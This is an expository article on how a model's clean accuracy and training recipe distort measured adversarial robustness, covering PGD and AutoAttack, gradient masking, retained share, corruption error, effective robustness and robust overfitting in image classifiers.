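# How a model's ordinary performance distorts measured adversarial robustness

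## What is compared when a defence is tested

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, though a growing part concerns language models. A defence is a change to the model, its training or the system around it that is intended to raise this robustness. To test a defence, experimenters attack the defended model and count how many of its answers stay correct.

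The number of answers a model still gets right under attack depends on more than its defence. A model that was accurate to begin with has more correct answers to keep. A model may also keep more of them if it copes well with random noise, or if its makers used more data, a larger network or a more careful training procedure. These ordinary properties can produce a gain that looks like the effect of a defence.

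### Attacks and defences

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to force an error. In most work on images, the attacker starts from a natural image x and may move only to images x′ that satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the two images and ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers assume that such a small change doesn't alter the true class, so a wrong answer on x′ is the model's mistake.

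On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker's usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single colour value. These values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value in an image by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted as their standard adversary. It computes the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the model's error fastest, takes a short step that way, pulls the image back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

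xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) )

L is the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small), θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label, α for the step size, and Π for the pull back into the budget. Mądry and colleagues also built a defence out of the attack. In adversarial training, the model learns from images that PGD has just altered to fool it, so that training searches for the weights with the smallest worst-case loss:

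min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

A model is robust on an image only if it answers correctly for every allowed perturbation, and checking them all is generally intractable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobustBench* that an attack therefore gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more errors. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. It is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer.

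The upper bound can be very loose. Under gradient masking, a defence misleads attacks that follow gradients, although misclassified inputs remain close to the original ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Numerical rounding can also cause gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly and 79.67% under a PGD attack with the usual loss. The model assigned the right class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. Dividing the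 model's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, gave a much more accurate measurement. Under a wider set of attacks, the model's accuracy was 40.22%.

That wider set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled so that researchers could skip the tuning attacks normally need. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which searches randomly without using gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

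A fixed set of attacks can still miss the weak point of a particular defence, so Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. One defence, which silences all but the strongest signals in each layer of the network, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and simply restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%. Looking for symptoms of masked gradients is not a reliable alternative. Athalye and colleagues listed five, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can show none of them and still owe its score to masking.

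### The usual experiment

The simplest experiment tests a baseline and a defended model against one attack at a stated budget. The baseline may be a standard model, trained ordinarily without a defence, or a model with an older defence. Two figures are reported for each model. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still classifies correctly under the attack.

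Papers often report other scores, and clean accuracy affects each one differently. The retained share is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal. For classifiers, researchers usually count only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, although Carlini and colleagues note that this convention varies. For language models and agents, researchers tend to report the attack success rate alongside utility, which is how well the system does its legitimate tasks.

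Mądry and colleagues came close to the ideal comparison by showing both the clean accuracy lost to the defence and the robustness gained. Their wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

Bunzel (2026) observes in *VanillaBench* that later papers almost always give the clean and robust accuracy of the defended model, compare these with each other or with earlier defences, and leave out the standard model. The natural place to look for comparisons is therefore RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up. The table below shows six of its CIFAR-10 entries at ε = 8/255, as they stood in April 2026. Two come from a single 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training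 against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

| Entry | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
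| Gowal and colleagues, with extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Small network with provable robustness | five-layer network | none | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Top entry | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million, synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training does have an effect. At this budget the standard model gets every attacked image wrong, so ordinary differences between models can hardly account for a score of 44% or 74% on their own. Comparing two defences is harder. The top entry scores nearly 30 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' model, but its network is also almost three times as deep, and it was trained on 300 million generated images in addition to the 50,000 that CIFAR-10 supplies for training. (The leaderboard mentions these images in a note, but its column for extra data is marked "no".) We can't tell from these two rows how much of the gap comes from a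 better defence method.

Differences of this kind are confounders because they affect the robustness score but are not part of the defence. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, single out architecture, training settings such as the length of training and the optimiser, and outside data. Carlini and colleagues add a less obvious source, the further changes that designers often make to offset a defence's side effects. These changes can themselves interfere with an attack. Another confounder is corruption robustness, which is accuracy on inputs that noise, blur or fog has degraded at random, with no attacker present. Two models can differ in it for reasons unrelated to any defence.

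A stronger attack does not remove this problem, because both models face it and the differences between them remain. Tests of language-model defences have a related problem. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same and changed only which text the defence could read during scoring. The defence's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four experimental conditions with one text and in none with another.

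### Three ways to misread the result

A model with low clean accuracy can look robust because its accuracy has little room to fall. Under attack, the small network in the table drops 12 points, the top entry 20 and Mądry and colleagues' model 43. Ranking the three by the size of the drop would put the small network first, even though it gets more than half of all clean images wrong. In the extreme case, a model gives every image the same label, as happened when Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD. With ten equally common classes, such a model is right 10% of the time with or without an attack, because its answer never changes.

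Researchers who study distribution shift, where the test data come from a different source than the training data, know this error well. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that methods meant to improve robustness narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar data, but tended to do so by lowering accuracy on the familiar data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes one remedy from that field, which is to predict a model's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy and credit it only with what exceeds the prediction. Another is to consider clean accuracy and robustness together. The accuracy–robustness frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both. The top entry is on the leaderboard's frontier, while the small network is far from it.

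With strong models, the opposite mistake is to credit the defence with a general improvement. Gowal and colleagues' two entries come from the same paper and use the same architecture, but the one with extra data is 8.7 points more robust. It is also 5.8 points more accurate on clean images, which suggests that the extra data made it a better classifier overall. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues flag such entries because extra data improves both clean and robust accuracy. If the model with extra data had also included a new defensive component, and its designers had compared it with the other model, they would have credited the component with all 8.7 points.

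The fault may also lie with the baseline, since almost any defence will beat one that nobody has tuned properly. Pan and Yao trained more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10 with the same small network, a ResNet-18. Plain adversarial training with PGD scored 44.33% under AutoAttack. It scored 50.49% with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average as the final model, though its clean accuracy was 3 points lower. NuAT, a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, scored 50.10%, also with weight averaging. That is almost 6 points better than the plain version of PGD training, but level with or slightly behind the averaged version. NuAT's real advantage is speed, as it trained in well under half the time.

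A results table can show a gap in the defence's favour either because the defended model had an advantage unrelated to the defence or because the baseline had an avoidable handicap. To check for the first, researchers have to give the baseline everything the defended model received apart from the defence itself. To check for the second, they have to find out how well the baseline's own method performs when it is applied carefully.

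### Two meanings of in-distribution robustness

In-distribution robustness is accuracy when inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data are perturbed. Some disagreements about these comparisons arise because this definition does not specify who or what does the perturbing.

The perturbations in a robustness test may be random or chosen by an attacker. In a random test, the experimenter adds random noise to a test image many times and records how often the model still answers correctly. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines a closely related quantity, probabilistic robustness, as the probability that a model's prediction stays the same under random perturbations. In a test with an attacker, the model fails on an image if any perturbation within the budget makes it answer wrongly. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures robustness in this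 sense, as accuracy under attack on ordinary test images.

The labels overlap in other ways. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) measures robustness to random noise around individual inputs, but notes that Gaussian noise can equally be regarded as a distribution shift, which would put the same test outside the distribution. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) uses a narrower adversarial definition, which requires the altered image to still belong to the distribution of natural images.

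A system can fail far more often under attack than by chance. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker deliberately searches for the failure. Li and colleagues report results for a CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand corruptions. It correctly classified 96.56% of clean images and an average of 83.54% across corrupted images and test sets from other sources, but only 1.00% of images under attack at the usual budget.

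## How clean accuracy enters each robustness score

Robust accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly before the attack as well as after it. An attacker who may change an image by up to ε may also leave it alone, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts against it from the start. The images that survive the attack are therefore a subset of the images that the model gets right on clean data. Suppose that a model classifies n_c of N test images correctly, and that n_r of those answers survive the attack. Then

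n_r / N = (n_c / N) × (n_r / n_c)

or, in words,

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × retained share

A model can raise its robust accuracy by raising its clean accuracy or by keeping a larger share of its correct answers under attack, and only the retained share has to do with resisting the attack. Gowal and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 models, one with extra training data and one without, are 8.7 points apart in robust accuracy. The model without extra data keeps 67.0% of its correct answers under attack. If it had kept that share but matched the other model's clean accuracy of 91.10%, its robust accuracy would have been 61.0% instead of 57.1%. So about 4 of the 8.7 points correspond to better clean accuracy, and the rest to a higher retained share. By the same calculation, only about 3 of the nearly 30 points between the leaderboard's top entry and Mądry and colleagues' model correspond to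 clean accuracy. This calculation doesn't identify causes, since extra data or a larger network can raise both factors.

The identity is exact only when an attacker picks the perturbation. Random noise sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, so accuracy under noise divided by clean accuracy is not exactly the share of correct answers that stayed correct.

### Scores that a weak model can win

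Write C for clean accuracy and R for robust accuracy. Two common scores measure what the attack takes away:

accuracy drop = C − R

attack success rate on correctly classified inputs = (C − R) / C = 1 − retained share

(The drop is different from the accuracy gap that Bunzel uses, which is the defended model's clean accuracy minus that of a standard model.)

This example compares three classifiers on a test with ten equally common classes. Model A is accurate but loses many of its correct answers under attack, model B is weaker, and the third classifier gives every image the same label.

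| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained share | Accuracy drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 52.6% | 45 points | 47.4% |
| B | 60% | 42% | 70% | 18 points | 30% |
| Constant classifier | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0 points | 0% |

Robust accuracy ranks A first, B second and the constant classifier last. The drop in accuracy, the attack success rate and the retained share all reverse this order, and the constant classifier gets a perfect score on all three.

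If an attacker alters a fraction p of the inputs, a model's overall accuracy is C − p(C − R), where C is its clean accuracy and R its accuracy under attack. That is 95 − 45p for A and 60 − 18p for B, so A is the better choice however often attacks occur. An agent too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions gets a low attack success rate in much the same way as the constant classifier.

The accuracy drop also has a geometric meaning. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

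robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Robust error (1 − R) is the sum of natural error (1 − C) and boundary error, so boundary error equals the accuracy drop, C − R. A training method that minimised only boundary error could succeed by producing a constant classifier, which has no boundary. TRADES, the defence that Zhang and colleagues derive from this split, minimises a combination of terms for both errors, with a parameter that sets their balance.

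They also give an example in which a constant classifier wins on robust accuracy itself. The inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in bands of width ε. The best ordinary classifier follows the bands, makes no natural errors and gets every input wrong under attack. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without the attack. However, the example breaks the usual assumption that a perturbation within the budget doesn't change the true class. A permitted change can move a point into a band where the other label is correct, but the answer is still scored against the original label. Where the assumption holds, a constant classifier can beat a competent model on robust accuracy only if the attack pushes the competent model's accuracy below chance, as it does with undefended networks on CIFAR-10.

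### Gains that come from clean accuracy alone

Robust accuracy has the opposite weakness as a measure of a defence, because it can rise when only clean accuracy has improved. Suppose a model has 80% clean accuracy and an attack overturns 40% of its correct answers, which gives a robust accuracy of 48%. Its designers add a component and retrain it for longer, and clean accuracy reaches 88%. The attack still overturns 40% of the model's correct answers, but robust accuracy rises by 4.8 points to 52.8%.

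Anyone who uses the model benefits from the 4.8-point gain, because they get more right answers under attack, so it would be wrong to call the retained share the better score. But the gain isn't evidence that the new component resists attacks.

The retained share can also fall when the model has not got worse. The model in this example newly classifies 8 images in every 100 correctly, and the retained share stays at 60% if 60% of those images survive the attack. Images that a model has only just learned to classify may well lie close to its decision boundary. If none of them survived, robust accuracy would stay at 48%, but the retained share would fall to 54.5%, the attack success rate would rise from 40% to 45.5%, and the drop from clean to robust accuracy would grow from 32 to 40 points. All three scores would be worse, even though the model was better on clean images and no worse under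 attack. Reporting clean and robust accuracy together avoids this problem, and readers can calculate the other scores from them.

### What goes in the denominator

An attack success rate is hard to interpret until we know which inputs it counts. For model B it is 30% if the experimenters attack only images that B classified correctly, 18% if they divide the same successes by all test images, and 58% if they also count as successes the images that B got wrong without an attack. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a robustness measure based on a model's internal statistics, calculates adversarial accuracy as one minus the attack success rate. This equals robust accuracy only under the third convention. The first would give B 70%, which is its retained share, and the second would give it 82%, which is higher than its clean accuracy.

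Definitions of an adversarial example also differ. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares three. Let f be the classifier, c the true label, x the original image and x′ the altered one.

- Prediction change requires f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the model's answer has to change.
- Error region requires f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer has to be wrong for the altered image.
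- Corrupted instance requires f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer has to differ from the original image's true label.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the three definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers, provided that small perturbations leave the true label unchanged. They can differ widely for weak classifiers. A constant classifier has no adversarial examples under the prediction-change definition, but it fails on nine images in ten under either of the others. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers use the prediction-change definition, which treats a wrong answer as robust as long as it stays the same.

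A good reason to attack only correctly classified images is that it keeps ordinary mistakes out of the results. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does this in a study of the paths PGD takes from the original image to the altered one. Its models have clean accuracies between 84% and 92%, so PGD attacks fairly similar sets of images for each model. The study leaves open how such an analysis would behave at very low clean accuracy.

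Models A and B are attacked on very different sets of images. Out of every 100 images, A is attacked on the 95 it classifies correctly, and B on only 60, which are probably the easier ones. Suppose that B's 60 are all among A's 95. A still classifies 50 images correctly under attack, and at most 35 of these can be outside B's set. So A keeps between 15 and 50 of the shared 60, which puts the attack's success rate against it on those images between 16.7% and 75%, compared with 30% for B. The published totals don't show which model resists the attack better on the images that both classify correctly beforehand, but the experimenters could find out by reporting results on that shared set.

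Researchers who use ratios must also choose whether to divide accuracies or errors, and the choice can change which model looks more robust. Suppose one model falls from 95% to 85% accuracy and another from 60% to 50%. Both lose 10 points. The first keeps 89% of its accuracy and the second keeps 83%, so the first looks more robust by that ratio. The second looks more robust when errors are compared, because its error rate grows by a quarter, from 40% to 50%, while the first model's triples, from 5% to 15%.

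*TS-Fault* (2026) benchmarks 21 forecasting models on time series with structural faults. It ranks robustness by relative degradation, which is the increase in a model's error relative to its error on clean data. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness was −0.544. The third most accurate model on clean data ranked last in robustness, and the three most robust models ranked 16th, 14th and 12th in clean accuracy. *TS-Fault* concludes that clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness. However, some of the negative correlation may be arithmetic, because dividing by a small clean error makes any given increase look large. Ranking by average error under faults gives a different order, with large pretrained models at the bottom because a few extreme cases inflate their averages. *TS-Fault* draws the same conclusion from this second ranking, which a small denominator can't explain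 because the ranking doesn't divide by clean error.

Absolute and relative scores can also differ on whether adversarial training helps. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tests models that estimate one quantity from other sensors, some of which fail. On heart-rate data, an adversarially trained model had a worse absolute score than its ordinary counterpart when sensors failed, because it was already worse on clean data, but its relative score ranked second among all the models. The paper treats the relative score as the true robustness gain, which the absolute score hides. That is reasonable for studying the training method, but anyone who needs a heart-rate estimate would still do better with the ordinary model. On vehicle data, the two models were about equally good when no sensors failed, and the adversarially trained one scored better on both measures.

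Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't make a score independent of it in practice. In *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors under noise, the retained share rose roughly linearly with accuracy across detectors, although the paper calls this share "relative robustness" and describes it as independent of absolute performance. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, combines relative and absolute degradation in a single score, so for the same drop in points, the model with lower clean accuracy scores worse. A combined score fixes the weighting, so readers who would weigh relative and absolute degradation differently still need both numbers.

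### Distance to the nearest error

Researchers can also let the attacker search for the smallest change that causes an error and report the size of that change, usually called the distortion. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, takes its distortion figures from successful attacks. A larger average distortion is meant to indicate a more robust model, but averaging over only the successful attacks can mislead in two ways.

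If a model classifies five images correctly, with nearest errors at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, its mean distance is 3. A weaker model might get the first three images wrong without any attack and match the first model on the other two. Its mean would be higher, at 4.5, because the average includes only the two images it classifies correctly.

The other problem arises if the attack searches only up to some distance, say 5. A defence that doubled all five distances would make them 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The attack would then succeed only on the first two images, and the mean distortion of successful attacks would still be 3, even though the model's resistance had doubled.

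*Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) avoids both errors by assigning each test image a distance and taking the median. The distance is zero if the model misclassifies the clean image, the size of the perturbation if the attack succeeds, and infinity if the attack fails. In the example above, the first model scores 3 and the weaker one 0. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a competition between attacks and defences, also used a median, but with a large fixed distance in place of infinity. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the limit on perturbation size and measuring the distance the attack needs, since an unlimited attack should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the image into a real example of another class.

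Saralajew and colleagues' results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, include a real case like that of models A and B. One of their models stores a single reference image for each digit and assigns every input to the closest. It reached 83% clean accuracy, against 99% for an ordinary convolutional network. With changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm (the straight-line distance between two images), the strongest attack on each image left the simple model with 49% accuracy and the network with 50%. Both had a median distance of 1.5. The two models were nearly equal on these measures, but the attack success rate on correctly classified images was 41% for the simple model and 49% for the network. A more elaborate model of the same family reached 97% clean accuracy and 77% under attack, with a median distance of 2.2. It did better than the network on every score except clean accuracy, so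 it ranks as more robust whichever denominator is used.

One graph contains all of these numbers. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluations should report the robustness–perturbation curve, which plots the fraction of inputs still classified correctly against the perturbation budget. The curve's height is clean accuracy at a budget of zero and robust accuracy at the chosen ε. The accuracy drop is the difference between these two heights, and the retained share is their ratio. Saralajew and colleagues' median is the budget at which the curve falls to 50%. Two curves that start at different heights may cross, and then the ranking depends on the budget.

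### Corruption error and its relative form

Research on random corruptions met the same problem and produced a well-known pair of scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption comes in five levels of severity. Some are much harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a model f, a corruption c and severity s, the corruption error is

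CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

where E is the error rate. Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error, or mCE. It is a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

A model with a low clean error rate starts with an advantage on this score. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second version that subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

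The average of this version is the Relative mCE. It compares how much accuracy two models lose, where mCE compares how many errors they make. The two scores gave different accounts of several years of progress:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
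| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while Relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvements were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements" and that robustness itself had barely changed.

With Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 88.6% on noisy ones, an increase of 45.1 points. ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to roughly 71%, an increase of 47 points. ResNet-50 makes about 80% as many errors as AlexNet on the noisy images, but its relative corruption error is 104 because its error rate rose more than AlexNet's.

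The conclusion depends on subtracting, though. Under noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 11.4% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 29%. AlexNet keeps a fifth of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps almost two fifths, so by this ratio ResNet-50 is nearly twice as robust. AlexNet is already wrong on most noisy images and has little accuracy left to lose, so a score based on the size of the loss makes it look more robust. Relative mCE also shares the main weakness of the accuracy drop. A classifier that gave every ImageNet picture the same label would get a perfect 0, although its mCE would be about 129.

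The relative score is still useful for finding improvements that clean accuracy can't explain. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121, whose layers reuse more of each other's outputs. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error rate (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and Relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0). Because DenseNet-121 was less accurate on clean images, clean accuracy can't explain its better results on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-50, another descendant of ResNet, improved on ResNet-50 in all three figures, with 22.9% clean error, an mCE of 68.2 and a Relative mCE of 88.6. Averaging a ResNet-50's predictions over ten crops of each image made it more accurate, but its mCE improved no faster than its accuracy.

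### Effective robustness

Subtracting or dividing by clean accuracy means guessing how robustness would change if only clean accuracy changed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) estimated that relationship by testing 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard ones, on data that differed from the training set. One test set was ImageNetV2, a new collection of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating the original procedure. Every model did worse on it, but among the standard models, accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

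Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the standard models and gave other models credit only for what exceeded it. They call this excess effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the prediction from the line. They fitted the line after converting each accuracy a to its logit, log(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

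They motivate the measure with two imaginary models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary data to 75% on shifted data, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%, so the second model's lead shrinks from 10 points to one. Suppose that standard models follow a line on which the shift lowers the logit of accuracy by 0.6. The line predicts shifted accuracies of 68.7% for the first model and 83.2% for the second. The first model's effective robustness is then +6.3 points and the second's is −7.2.

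This corrects for the kind of gain that longer training or better tuning can bring. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models on several image datasets. On CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of its test set, changing a model's size, training settings, training length or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods that predate deep learning fell on the line. Taori and colleagues likewise found that different architectures offered little robustness beyond what their clean accuracy predicted. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, but these gained only about 1 to 2 points on the test sets built from new photographs. One network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

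A model can be above the line and still be a bad choice because its accuracy on shifted data is low. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on neighbouring video frames, counting an image as correct only if the model classified every nearby frame correctly. On one of the two video datasets, these models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 without the defence. They were above the line because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted very low accuracy on the shifted frames. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report how much the defence changes shifted accuracy, acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the defended version of f. They call this relative robustness (a different quantity from the one with the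 same name in *Robust Onion*) and require a useful defence to improve both effective and relative robustness. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) makes the same point about a model with high effective robustness and low accuracy on shifted data.

The score also depends on which models define the line. If the standard models in the imaginary example had lost 1.2 on the logit scale instead of 0.6, the second model's effective robustness would have been +2.9 instead of −7.2. Real models can also follow different lines. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* fits separate lines to 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC, another image collection. Miller and colleagues needed a separate line for pretrained models on wildlife photographs, but not on satellite images. *Why do classifier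 accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) attributes the line to similarity between models, which tend to get the same images right. This implies that a line fitted to one family of models may fit a very different family poorly.

Sometimes no line fits well enough to be usable. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy on a medical task scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue images from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation between models. The figure rose to 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images.

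Miller and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect trouble with attacks. In their model, two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, each with standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the class centres by α and the spread by γ, and adds a displacement of length λ in a random direction. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − η,

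| Φ⁻¹(acc₂) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) | ≤ (λ / γσ) √(2 log(2/η) / d)

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, plays the same part as the logit. The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, so all classifiers end up close to a line of slope α/γ. The reason is that in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on. The displacement therefore does little to any of them. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the direction that hurts it most, and then the proof no longer applies. Miller and colleagues note that models with similar ordinary accuracy can indeed differ widely under attack, depending on how their makers trained them.

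Effective robustness may therefore fail to correct for clean accuracy when the test is adversarial. Taori and colleagues calculated it for PGD attacks, but at budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255, well below the 8/255 usual on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of zero. If other standard models also score zero, the baseline is zero whatever their clean accuracy, and a defended model's effective robustness equals its uncorrected robust accuracy. Researchers could instead fit the line to adversarially trained models, which would show whether a new defence beats older defences with the same clean accuracy.

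## Training settings whose gains are credited to the defence

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model scores 44.04% under AutoAttack on the RobustBench leaderboard. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used the same architecture and the same defence, PGD adversarial training, and its model scored 52.19%. Better ordinary classification doesn't explain the 8-point gain, because the later model's clean accuracy was a point lower. The two models differ in their training recipe, which includes how long training runs, which saved version of the model researchers keep, and the values of several routine settings. If the designers of a new defence used the later recipe and compared their result with the published 44.04%, they would credit their defence with about 8 points that plain adversarial training could also have gained.

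### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary training, a network's performance on test images usually keeps improving even after it has memorised the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training for too long can make a model less robust. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which reduces the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) after 100 and 150 passes through the training data. Shortly after the first reduction, the model's error rate under PGD at ε = 8/255 dropped to 43.2%. From then on, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, but the error rate on attacked test images climbed to 51.4%. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

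Early stopping avoids most of the increase in robust error by keeping a version of the model from before the increase began. It lowered the robust error on CIFAR-10 from 31.1% to 28.4% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 128/255. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the robust error rose from a best of 62.7% to 85.5% with further training.

TRADES, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built from natural and boundary error, seemed substantially better than PGD training largely because its training stopped early. Its code ended training one pass through the data after the learning rate fell, and the reported robust error was 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues let the code run to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. They then applied early stopping to plain PGD training, with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, and got an error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result.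 They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on PGD training.

In that comparison, Rice and colleagues chose the version of the PGD model that did best on the test set, which can understate its error. To measure the effect, they trained a smaller network and chose a version using 1,000 images held out from the training set. That version had a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set. The difference is small here, but it is still unfair to compare one model's best version with another's last.

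Early stopping also did better than other common remedies for overfitting. On the smaller network, Rice and colleagues tried penalising large weights, cutting patches out of training images, and blending pairs of training images. Models trained to the end with these methods had a robust error of at least 48.8%. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by a standard classifier, the best version had a robust error of 40.2%.

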